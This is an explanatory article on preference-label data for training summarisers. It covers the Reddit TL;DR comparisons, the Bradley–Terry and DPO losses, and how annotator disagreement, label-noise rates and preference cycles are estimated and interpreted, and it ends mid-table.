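# Annotator disagreement, label noise and intransitive preferences in human feedback data for summarisation

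## How comparisons of summaries are collected and used in training

A preference label records which of two summaries of the same text a person judged better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these labels and train summarisers on them, so faults in the labels can end up in the model. Annotators, the people who supply the labels, often disagree with one another, and some labels are plainly wrong. Separate judgements on three summaries can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, so that no ranking is consistent with all three judgements.

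Developers adopted comparisons because the alternatives had faults. A summariser can learn by imitating summaries that people wrote, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, objected that this training treats an invented fact the same as a harmless choice of synonym. People can also score each summary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried this early on and found that people struggled to give consistent scores on a fine scale, while comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Their annotators picked the best of four texts, whereas the 2020 team, which included several of the same OpenAI researchers, used pairs.

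### The Reddit TL;DR comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues built the standard dataset from Reddit, where people who write a long post often add a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a line or two. They kept 123,169 of about 3 million such posts, all from forums that a general reader can follow and all with an author's summary of 24 to 48 tokens (word pieces). They chose this narrow range to limit the effect of length on the judgements. They did not use the more common CNN/Daily Mail news articles because simple copying does very well there. Their annotators even preferred the first three sentences of an article to its official summary.

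The final training set contains 64,832 comparisons. The summaries came from the Reddit posters themselves and from models with 750 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Some of these models had been trained only to imitate human summaries, and others had also been trained on earlier labels. The team did not plan the mix systematically. According to the paper's appendix, about 28,000 comparisons set a human-written summary against a model's, and about 27,000 compared two summaries from the same model. The hardest comparisons in the project were between two summaries from the same model, which can be very close in quality.

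The researchers hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators did paid practice on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They stayed on only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The written instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers set no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, so annotators had to learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

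For each comparison, an annotator first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. The researchers wanted these "naive interpretations" because a reader who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. The annotator then rated on a 9-point scale how confident they were that summary A was better than B, or the reverse. The notes released with the data, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), include a sample record about a car accident in the Netherlands. The annotator wrote "Unclear what happened" for the human-written summary but still chose it over the model's, with a confidence of 8.

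Each comparison was usually labelled by only one annotator. The researchers knew that several labels per pair would be more reliable, but chose to cover more pairs instead. About 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers calculate agreement rates and show annotators where they differed from others. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data.

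Later papers usually give a larger size for the dataset. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the project in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and trained on 92,858 comparisons from the released training split. The difference probably comes from batches that OpenAI collected after the main training data. OpenAI describes batches 3 to 10 as the training data for its last supervised models and the later batches as mainly for evaluation.

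These data are old and come from small models, which makes them a poor choice for building a good summariser in 2026. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either on the TL;DR labels or on comparisons in which language models had written and judged the summaries. Training on the synthetic data gave better results at every budget they tried. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best model trained on synthetic data beat the dataset's preferred summaries 72% of the time, against 59% for a model trained on 10,000 human comparisons. A language model also did the final judging, so part of the gap may be because it prefers the same kinds of summaries as the models that produced the synthetic data.

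Researchers still use the dataset to compare training methods, as in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), and to study bad labels under controlled conditions. Huang and colleagues say it is practical because the texts are short, so training takes little compute, and because a bad summary usually has faults that are easy to name, such as a missing point or a made-up fact. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) flip a share of the labels at random and measure how much each method's performance drops. The released records also include annotator identifiers and, in many cases, confidence ratings, so researchers can use them to study the annotators as well as the models.

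### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward-model loss

Training on comparisons requires some link between a person's choice and the quality of the two texts. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. It gives each summary one number, its score r, and sets

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

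where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.8 gives 69%, and a lead of 1.5 gives 82%. Only the difference matters. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so the labels fix the scores for a given post only up to a constant.

The element of chance in annotators' choices can be explained in two ways. In the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) assume that a decision maker perceives each option's score plus a random disturbance, so the same person may answer differently on another day. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula above results. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) instead draw an annotator at random from a population. Each annotator has a fixed bias for or against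 each summary and would always give the same answer, so chance comes only from which annotator is drawn. A 69% probability of preferring one summary can therefore mean that a single person would choose it 69% of the time, or that 69% of the population would always choose it. One label per pair is not enough to tell these apart.

A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single score for a post and a summary. The developer fits it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of one label is σ(r_w − r_l), where w is the summary that won and l the one that lost. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, which gives the loss

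L = −average of log σ(r_w − r_l).

Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.4. It then predicts that the annotator will choose A with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator chose A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the annotator chose B. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training changes the gap between the two scores, and its size equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected summary. The slope therefore has size 0.31 towards a wider gap if the annotator chose A, and 0.69 towards a narrower gap if the annotator chose B. A label to which the model gave a low probability thus changes the model more than an expected one, whether or not the label is correct.

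With many labels on the same pair, these pushes balance when the predicted probability matches the observed share. If a share p of annotators choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, four votes out of seven give a gap of 0.29. With a single label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no balance point. In practice, the gap stays limited because training is short and the same network has to score every other summary too. Sun and colleagues note that each text is typically compared with only one other, so N texts yield N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate N separate scores. A reward model can still work because it predicts the score from features of the text that recur across posts.

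The reward model's score is then used to train the summariser. In the OpenAI project, the summariser wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the summariser to earn higher scores. A penalty, weighted by a number β, kept the summariser from drifting too far from the model it started as.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the summariser gives to summary y of post x, and π_ref for the same probability under the starting model. For any reward r, the summariser that best trades reward against drift has a known form:

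π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible summary of the post, which makes it too expensive to compute. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both summaries of a post, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

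L_DPO = −average of log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The implicit score of a summary, β log(π/π_ref), measures how much more probable the summary has become since training began, so a high initial probability does not itself raise the score. At the first step π equals π_ref, so every implicit score is zero and each summary in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred.

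If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of summary A from −42 to −38 and lowered that of summary B from −40 to −44, the implicit scores are 0.4 and −0.4. The gap is 0.8, as in the earlier example, so the predicted probability that A wins is again 69%, and the loss is 0.37 if A won. Each update makes the winning summary more probable relative to the losing one, and the update is larger for pairs that the implicit scores put in the wrong order. DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that one number per summary accounts for every choice, so a cycle of preferences contradicts the assumption behind either loss.

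### Disagreement, wrong labels and cycles

Two annotators disagree when they choose different summaries in the same comparison. Stiennon and colleagues give a hard example, a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary covers several of her troubles but inaccurately says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is entirely accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second.

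A label is wrong if it differs from a stated reference judgement, and the label noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. The reference can be an expert's choice, a majority's or a model's, and the rate depends on which is used. Of the seven labels on the bride's post, three are wrong if the reference is the majority and four are wrong if it is a strict fact-checker. Papers on training methods often assume a hidden "clean" label that noise sometimes flips. Qu and colleagues do this, but they treat the clean label itself as random. If the true chance of A winning is 69%, then 31% of clean labels will favour B, so a label can go against the majority without having been flipped.

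Preferences among summaries are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Three preferences that break this rule form a cycle. There are eight ways to label the three pairs, of which six match a ranking and two are cycles. No scores can reproduce a cycle, because they would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A.

Annotator disagreement, label noise and intransitive preferences can each occur without the others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) points out that even skilled and attentive annotators can mislabel an ambiguous item. Two annotators who misread a vague summary in the same way can agree on the worse one. An annotator who compares three summaries in pairs can get every pair backwards and still produce a consistent ranking.

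If each pair has a single right answer, every disagreement contains a wrong label. Chew and colleagues therefore allow for tasks in which each annotator has their own true answer, and a label is wrong only if it misreports that answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It counts misread instructions and misplaced clicks as errors, and treats disagreement that stems from real ambiguity or differing values as legitimate variation. By that standard, all seven labels on the bride's post could be right. Annotators can also disagree without anyone's preferences forming a cycle. If one person ranks three summaries A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, they differ on every pair even though each person's preferences are fully transitive.

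A single annotator can produce a cycle, so cycles can arise without any disagreement between annotators. If the labels are judged against a ranking, at least one of the three labels in the cycle must be wrong. If they are judged against the annotator's own considered choice on each pair, all three may be right, for instance when the annotator prefers A to B for accuracy, B to C for coverage and C to A for brevity. A wrong label does not always produce a cycle. If the reference ranking is A, B, C, flipping the label between A and C creates a cycle, but flipping the label between A and B, or between B and C, only swaps two neighbours in the ranking.

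## How the share of wrong labels is estimated

The TL;DR comparisons have no known correct answers, so researchers estimate the error rate from how often the labels differ from a second set of judgements. The estimate for the same dataset can be 14% or 37%, depending on which judgements they use as the reference.

### How often people agree

Each question in the 2019 project offered four summaries, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five annotators each, and two authors later answered a sample of 100 of these questions themselves. On Reddit posts, the two authors agreed with each other 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the annotators.

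The paper gives two figures for how often an author agreed with an annotator on these posts, 46% in the main text and 38% in the appendix. For both tasks the main text covers, its author-annotator figures match the appendix's figures for agreement between annotators, so the 46% probably comes from the wrong row of the table. If 38% is right, the annotators agreed with each other more than they did with the researchers. That would fit the 2020 team's complaint that annotators on the earlier project had judged something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

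In the 2020 project, people chose between two summaries, so chance agreement is 50%. Stiennon and colleagues ignored how confident each person was when they calculated agreement, and they left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. On the training comparisons, the hired annotators agreed with the researchers, who had written the instructions, about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. The researchers labelled the most comparisons in a set of summary pairs from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On that set, they agreed with annotators 77% of the time. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which is close to the annotators' 72% agreement with each other on the training comparisons.

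How often researchers agreed depended on which summaries they compared. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries were varied samples from a single model trained by reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when one came from a model trained only by imitation and the other from the Reddit poster. On news articles, annotators agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

After researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. This figure is not comparable with the others because the judgements were no longer independent. It does suggest that few of the disagreements were firm. One researcher may have pointed out something the other had missed, or one may have given way.

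### From agreement to an error rate

If two annotators agree 72% of the time, they disagree 28% of the time. That 28% would be the label noise rate if one of them were always right, but usually both can make mistakes.

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that each annotator misses it with the same probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

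a = (1 − e)² + e².

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

With a = 0.72, the square root is 0.66 and e is about 0.17. Both annotators are right on 69% of pairs and both are wrong on 3%. On the remaining 28%, exactly one of the two labels is wrong, so the wrong labels in these pairs make up 14% of all labels. Adding the 3% from pairs where both are wrong brings the share of wrong labels to 17%.

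The formula can be extended to two people with different error rates, e₁ and e₂:

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

If the second person never errs, this reduces to a = 1 − e₁, and the error rate is again the full 28%. The more reliable the second person is, the more of the disagreement comes from wrong labels.

For summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the extended formula unexpectedly gives the annotators a lower error rate than the researchers. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that they were wrong 16% of the time. They agreed with the annotators 77% of the time, which then implies that the annotators were wrong only 10% of the time. This gap is weak evidence that the annotators were better judges, because both groups would have an error rate of 13% if the researchers' true rate of agreement with each other were 77%, one standard error higher.

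### Testing the estimate with a majority of three

An agreement rate of 72% can arise in different ways. Annotators might have the same 17% chance of error on every pair. Or they might all agree on 44% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 56%. Two coin tosses match half the time, so the agreement rate would again be 0.44 + 0.28 = 0.72. But half of the coin tosses would differ from any fixed answer, so 28% of all labels would differ from it, compared with 17% in the first case.

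Stiennon and colleagues published results that help separate these two cases. On comparisons that several annotators labelled, a single annotator's choice matched the researchers' 72% of the time, while the most common choice among three annotators matched theirs 77% of the time.

With equal, independent errors, a majority of three is wrong if two or three of its members are wrong:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.075 for e = 0.17.

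If the researcher also errs 17% of the time, the majority and the researcher agree with probability 0.925 × 0.83 + 0.075 × 0.17, or about 78%. If the disagreement came from coin tosses, agreement with the researcher would stay at 72%, because a majority of three coin tosses is as random as one. The observed 77% is much closer to the 78% predicted from equal errors.

These two predictions are the ends of a range. Let p be the share of people who would choose summary A on a given pair, and let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for a unanimous choice. If the researcher is simply another draw from the same population, the single-label agreement rate is (1 + mean of d²)/2, and a majority of three adds

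(mean of d² − mean of d⁴) / 4.

An agreement rate of 72% fixes the mean of d² at 0.44. The gain is then largest, at 6 points, when every pair divides annotators to the same degree, and zero when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. A gain of 5 points is consistent with some variation in difficulty. For example, the minority share could be about 10% on half of the pairs and 26% on the other half, which reproduces both the 72% and the 77%. The average error rate would then be 18%, close to the simple estimate.

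The test assumes that the researchers err about as often as the annotators, that each person's errors are independent of everyone else's, and that the comparisons with three labels resemble the rest of the training data. The paper gives no error bar for the gain, and most of its agreement rates have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so the difference between 77% and 78% could easily be due to chance.

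A larger limitation is that the calculation measures the size of the minority without showing that the minority is wrong. Suppose that on one pair in ten, 83% of people choose the worse summary because it misleads them in the same way. The agreement rates and the gain from voting would not change, but the true error rate would be 23% instead of 17%. If the minority has different priorities, its labels may not be errors.

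Another experiment in the same paper provides a partial check on shared errors. The team asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people to compare the two versions, and they chose the edited one 84.1% of the time. If the edited version is counted as the correct choice, 16% of these choices were wrong, which is close to the 17% derived from agreement. However, pairs that differ only by small edits are unusual, and the editors came from the same pool of annotators and may have tended to make the same mistakes.

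The noise rate is lower if the reference is the majority of three labels on the same pair of summaries. When the three labels are not unanimous, one is outvoted, and two of the three pairs of annotators disagree. The share of outvoted labels is therefore half the disagreement rate, or 14% if annotators disagree 28% of the time. This is lower than 17% because the majority is sometimes wrong, and each label counts towards the majority it is compared with.

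### Kappa, alpha and more recent summaries

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer, then

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When pairs of summaries are shown in random order, the chance agreement c is about 0.5, so kappa is about 2a − 1, where a is the observed agreement. Under the equal-error model, this equals (1 − 2e)², so an error rate e of 17% corresponds to a kappa of 0.44.

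The same correction puts the 2019 choices among four summaries on a comparable scale. Agreement is 0.48 between the authors, 0.28 between annotators and, if the appendix figure is right, only 0.17 between authors and annotators. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.28 to 0.44 between the two projects, although the tasks differed in more than the number of options.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of annotators and when some labels are missing, and it can count ratings of 1 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. For plain choices between two summaries, it is nearly the same as kappa. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, in which values above 0.80 are strong, values from 0.67 to 0.80 are acceptable and lower values are weak.

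| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, hardest TL;DR pairs | 65% | 0.30 | 23% |
| Annotators, news articles | 66.9% | 0.34 | 21% |
| Annotators, TL;DR training data | 72% | 0.44 | 17% |
| Researchers, easiest TL;DR pairs | 80% | 0.60 | 11% |
| Needed for "acceptable" agreement | 83.5% | 0.67 | 9% |
| Needed for "strong" agreement | 90% | 0.80 | 5% |

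Even the easiest TL;DR pairs fall below this standard. The thresholds come from content analysis, in which coders sort texts by written definitions, whereas choosing between two similar summaries depends more on the annotator's own judgement.

Chance correction can also make good agreement look poor when one label is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Coders agreed on more than 85% of texts, yet alpha was below 0.45. If two coders each mark 10% of texts as positive, they will agree on 82% by chance, so 88% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33. This problem hardly affects preference labels, because shuffling the order of the two summaries makes each answer about equally common.

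Recent figures for summaries by current models are higher, but they mostly come from different tasks. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had three annotators rate each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The summaries were written by people and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Alpha ranged from 0.70 to 0.84.

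Part of this agreement comes from selection. Of 787 people who took the qualifying test, 167 passed, which required ratings that tracked those of experts. The team sent reminders whenever alpha fell below 0.70 and removed the ratings of anyone who drifted too far from the other annotators. These steps probably removed some careless work, but they also favour people who judge summaries as the experts do. Each alpha also covers only one quality, so it does not measure how often two annotators would prefer the same summary overall.

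Agreement depends heavily on what annotators are asked. In SummEval, an older collection of rated news summaries, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found an alpha of 0.80 among experts for consistency with the source and only 0.40 for relevance. Between experts and crowd workers, alpha was never above 0.25. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators answered narrower questions. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.86 when matching key facts to summary sentences and 0.63 when checking a summary's facts against the source. But they could consult several language models on difficult cases, so their answers may not have been fully independent.

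Training also raises agreement. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha for ratings of product-review summaries rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds of annotation, partly because the guidelines on what counted as relevant became clearer. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) used direct comparisons of two summaries and required its evaluators to exceed a kappa of 0.70 on calibration tasks before they started. Those tasks may be easier than the comparisons that follow.

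These results suggest that a developer who selects annotators strictly and asks narrow questions can get much higher agreement, but they don't show that the TL;DR labels are better than they seemed. The developer then has to decide how to combine the separate answers into one preference, which the TL;DR project left to each annotator.

### Models as the reference

Many papers quote noise rates calculated by comparing labels with a model's preferences. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compiled a table of such rates and concluded that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. They call a label noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference. For TL;DR, the table lists 22% for an AI annotator and 21.3–27% for reward models. The 22% and the 27%, however,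 come from comparing models with ordinary annotators' labels.

The 22% comes from an experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). PaLM 2, a Google language model, chose between pairs of TL;DR summaries, and its choices matched the human labels 78% of the time. The experiment treated the human labels as correct, so 22% is the model's error rate, not the share of human labels that are wrong.

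Disagreement is symmetric, so one could instead treat PaLM 2's labels as the reference and count each disagreement as an error in the human labels. The estimated noise rate would then depend on the model version and the prompt, even though the human labels stayed the same. The largest version disagreed with 22% of them, a smaller one with 26% and the smallest with 37%. When Lee and colleagues gave the largest version detailed instructions and eight worked examples, its disagreement rose to 30%.

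The 78% is also favourable to the model because the team kept only labels that annotators had given with high confidence. The team concluded that the model did well by comparing this figure with a 73–77% rate of agreement between people, but that rate also includes low-confidence labels, and people presumably agree more often on clear cases.

The formula for unequal errors shows that a single disagreement rate is consistent with many pairs of error rates. If 17% of the confident human labels in this sample were wrong, 78% agreement would imply that PaLM 2 was wrong 8% of the time. If 10% of the labels were wrong, the model's error rate would be 15%. Both calculations assume that the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. If the model and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

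The 27% comes from *SLiC-HF*, in which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained two models with 11 billion parameters on the TL;DR labels. Their ranking model, which reads both summaries together and picks one, matched 73.2% of the validation labels, and their reward model matched 71.3%. The 27% is therefore the ranking model's disagreement rate, although the table of Gao and colleagues lists it under reward models. The reward model's disagreement rate is 29%. The 21.3% presumably comes from the other paper the table cites for this entry, by Munos and colleagues.

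If 17% of the validation labels are wrong, even a model that always finds the better summary will match only 83% of them. The ranking model matches 73.2%, so if its errors are independent of the label errors, it is wrong about 15% of the time. Its 27% disagreement with the labels is then made up of the roughly 14% of pairs where only the label is wrong and the 12% where only the model is wrong. Both are wrong on another 2.5% of pairs, which count as agreement. The 15% is probably too low, because a model trained on the labels will pick up some of the annotators' shared mistakes.

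For their own experiments, Gao and colleagues needed a way to rank any pair of summaries, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on the TL;DR preferences and treated its rankings as correct. They could then add known amounts of noise to these rankings to study how noise affects training. But the reward model was trained on labels that already contained errors, so a noise rate of 0% in these experiments means perfect agreement with the model, and human readers may still disagree with it.

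Newer AI judges still have this problem. In the study by Liu and colleagues, five current models matched the human majority on 71.5–84.2% of pairs, depending on the model and the quality judged. Agreement was highest on informativeness and lowest on coherence. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) reports much lower agreement when readers chose between summaries of research papers, some of them personalised. Across 420 choices by 20 readers, alpha between the readers and the automatic judges was about 0. If those judges were the reference, about half of the readers' choices would count as wrong, but a simpler explanation is that the judges could not predict what each reader wanted.

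An AI judge can also be checked against itself without human labels. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed each pair of summaries to four AI judges twice, reversing the order the second time. If a judge picks the summary in the first position both times, its verdicts conflict and at least one must be wrong. When the judges had to choose a winner, this happened on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Since at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, at least 12% to 26% of all verdicts must be wrong.

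A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on 50% of pairs, so the worst result is no better than chance. The summaries were similar in length and quality, which made the task hard. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44–65% when judges were allowed to call a tie and had to reflect on the summaries before choosing. The check gives only a lower limit on errors, because it misses cases where a judge prefers the worse summary in both orders.

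### Confident learning

Researchers can also use a model to look for individual labels that are probably wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Cleanlab, a software library for a method called confident learning. Their estimates of the share of wrong labels ranged from 1.4% to 47.8% across five public preference datasets, none of them for summarisation.

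Confident learning starts with a classifier that predicts the label of each item. The developer trains it several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, so that each prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that item's label. The method then sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the classifier gives that class among items labelled with it. If items labelled "good" have an average probability of 0.7 of being good, an item labelled "bad" with a 0.8 probability of being good is above the threshold and counts as a probable error. The method uses the number of probable errors to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, and it flags the most suspicious ones.

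| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues take these figures as evidence that noise is widespread and sometimes severe. But the gap between the first three datasets and the last two probably has more to do with the format of the data than with how carefully the annotators worked. The Pan team's method works on single responses. PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain ratings of single responses, which the team split at the median into two classes. HH-RLHF consists of comparisons instead. Its 321,600 items are almost exactly twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues count in it,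 so Pan's team apparently split each pair into a "good" response and a "bad" one.

Splitting pairs in this way creates apparent errors even when every label is correct. If responses range evenly from worst to best, are paired at random, and the better one always wins, a response that is better than 60% of the others wins 60% of its comparisons. A classifier given only this response is most accurate if it labels the response good, but that contradicts the 40% of comparisons that the response correctly lost. Across all responses, the best possible classifier would contradict 25% of the labels. Confident learning would flag fewer, because its thresholds would be two-thirds for each class in this example, but it would still count one correct label in nine as a probable error.

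Other results make it unlikely that 48% of the SHP labels are wrong. If that many were wrong in unpredictable ways, no model could match more than about 52% of the labels on new pairs, yet Gao and colleagues list a reward model that matched 73.7%. A noise rate of 39% in HH-RLHF would similarly limit agreement to 61%, but PaLM 2 matched up to 69% of its helpfulness labels and 72% of its harmlessness labels in experiments by Lee and colleagues.

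A researcher who applied confident learning to TL;DR could avoid this problem by using a classifier that reads both summaries, but the flagged labels would still depend on what the classifier had learned. The largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested on edited summaries was biased towards long ones. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A classifier with the same bias would tend to flag labels that correctly favoured the shorter summary.

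## Why annotators disagree about summaries

An agreement rate of 72% measures how often annotators disagree, but not why. The two summaries may be about equally good, or each may be better on a different criterion. Annotators may also have different tastes, read carelessly, or answer differently when the developer changes the task. The cause matters because a developer can learn from a close vote or a difference in taste, but not from a careless answer.

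### Close pairs

A few TL;DR pairs have more than twenty labels. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples with 22 votes each. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and voted 22 to 0 on the other.

In both summaries of the evenly split pair, the writer asks whether to spend a road trip across the US revisiting childhood places or seeing new ones, and in one the writer also asks for the best route. In the unanimous pair, the writer is dating a married man. The winning summary says that he is separated but still lives with his wife, and that none of the writer's friends are supportive. The losing summary omits the separation, and its sentence about what friends "see when they look at me" makes little sense.

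Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on this difference in quality, which they call the "quality differential". If fewer than 87% of annotators preferred the winner, a 22–0 vote would have less than a 5% chance of happening. An 87% preference corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.9.

The even split is hard to reconcile with a single error rate for all pairs. If every annotator had an independent 17% chance of error on every pair, 22 annotators would split evenly on about one pair in 3,200. Gooding and Mansoor chose their examples for contrast, but at that rate even several hundred pairs with this many votes would probably not include an even split. Some pairs must therefore be much harder than others.

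Annotators' confidence ratings also suggest that some pairs are harder to judge than others. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, sampled 5,000 TL;DR comparisons and found that annotators rated the winner "definitely" better in 30% of them and only "possibly" better in 26%. GPT-4, which did not see these ratings, chose the same summary as the annotator on 81% of the "definitely" pairs and 61% of the "possibly" pairs. If low confidence came only from cautious annotators, GPT-4 should have done about equally well on both. Close pairs also become more common as models improve. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) found that annotators' ideas of the best summary varied most when they compared good summaries from strong models.

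People sometimes change their minds when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. They were least consistent where they had first called one response "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and none of the texts were summaries. Still, if people are this inconsistent about summaries, random changes of mind could account for most of the disagreement between TL;DR annotators.

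### Conflicting criteria

Annotators can also disagree when the two summaries have different strengths, as with the bride's post about shopping for a wedding dress. Summary A contains a mistake but covers more of the post, including her trouble getting her bridal party together, while Summary B is accurate but narrow. Neither mentions that her mother left when she was 14.

The instructions ranked essence above accuracy, which favours summary A. But "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", so each annotator had to decide how much the mistake mattered.

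A small example shows how this can produce a split. Stiennon and colleagues also had annotators rate single summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy and coverage. Any statement that the post does not support limits the accuracy score to 5. Suppose two annotators would both give summary A 4 for accuracy and 5 for coverage, and summary B 7 for accuracy and 2 for coverage. If an annotator puts a weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on coverage, the totals are

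A: 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − w

B: 7w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 5w.

An annotator chooses summary A if their weight w is below 0.5. One with a weight of 0.4 chooses A by 4.6 to 4.0, and one with a weight of 0.6 chooses B by 5.0 to 4.4. They choose different summaries even though they agree on every individual score and neither has misread anything.

The real vote of 4 to 3 is weaker evidence than it seems in the example. The researchers picked this comparison out of ten to illustrate the conflict, and all ten came from pairs on which each summary had at least 40% of the votes, so the example doesn't show how common such conflicts are. Seven annotators with no clear preference could also have split 4 to 3. To tell a conflict from the lack of a clear preference, one would have to check whether the annotators who chose the accurate summary here also favour accuracy on other posts.

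### Which features annotators favour

Hu and colleagues estimated how much various features influence the choice between summaries. They had GPT-4 break each summary into facts and check whether the post supported each fact and whether the fact belonged to the post's main focus. GPT-4 also judged style, purpose, fluency and clarity. The researchers measured length and coverage with automatic counts.

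The team then treated the features as players in a tournament. When a summary won, each of its features counted as beating each feature of the losing summary, except for features that both had. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results gives each feature a strength s, and the chance that feature i beats feature j is s_i / (s_i + s_j). The published strengths imply these chances:

| Favoured feature | Strength | Opposite feature | Strength | Chance that the favoured feature wins |
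|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invented facts | 0.0377 | Many invented facts | 0.0067 | 85% |
| No off-focus facts | 0.0378 | Many off-focus facts | 0.0100 | 79% |
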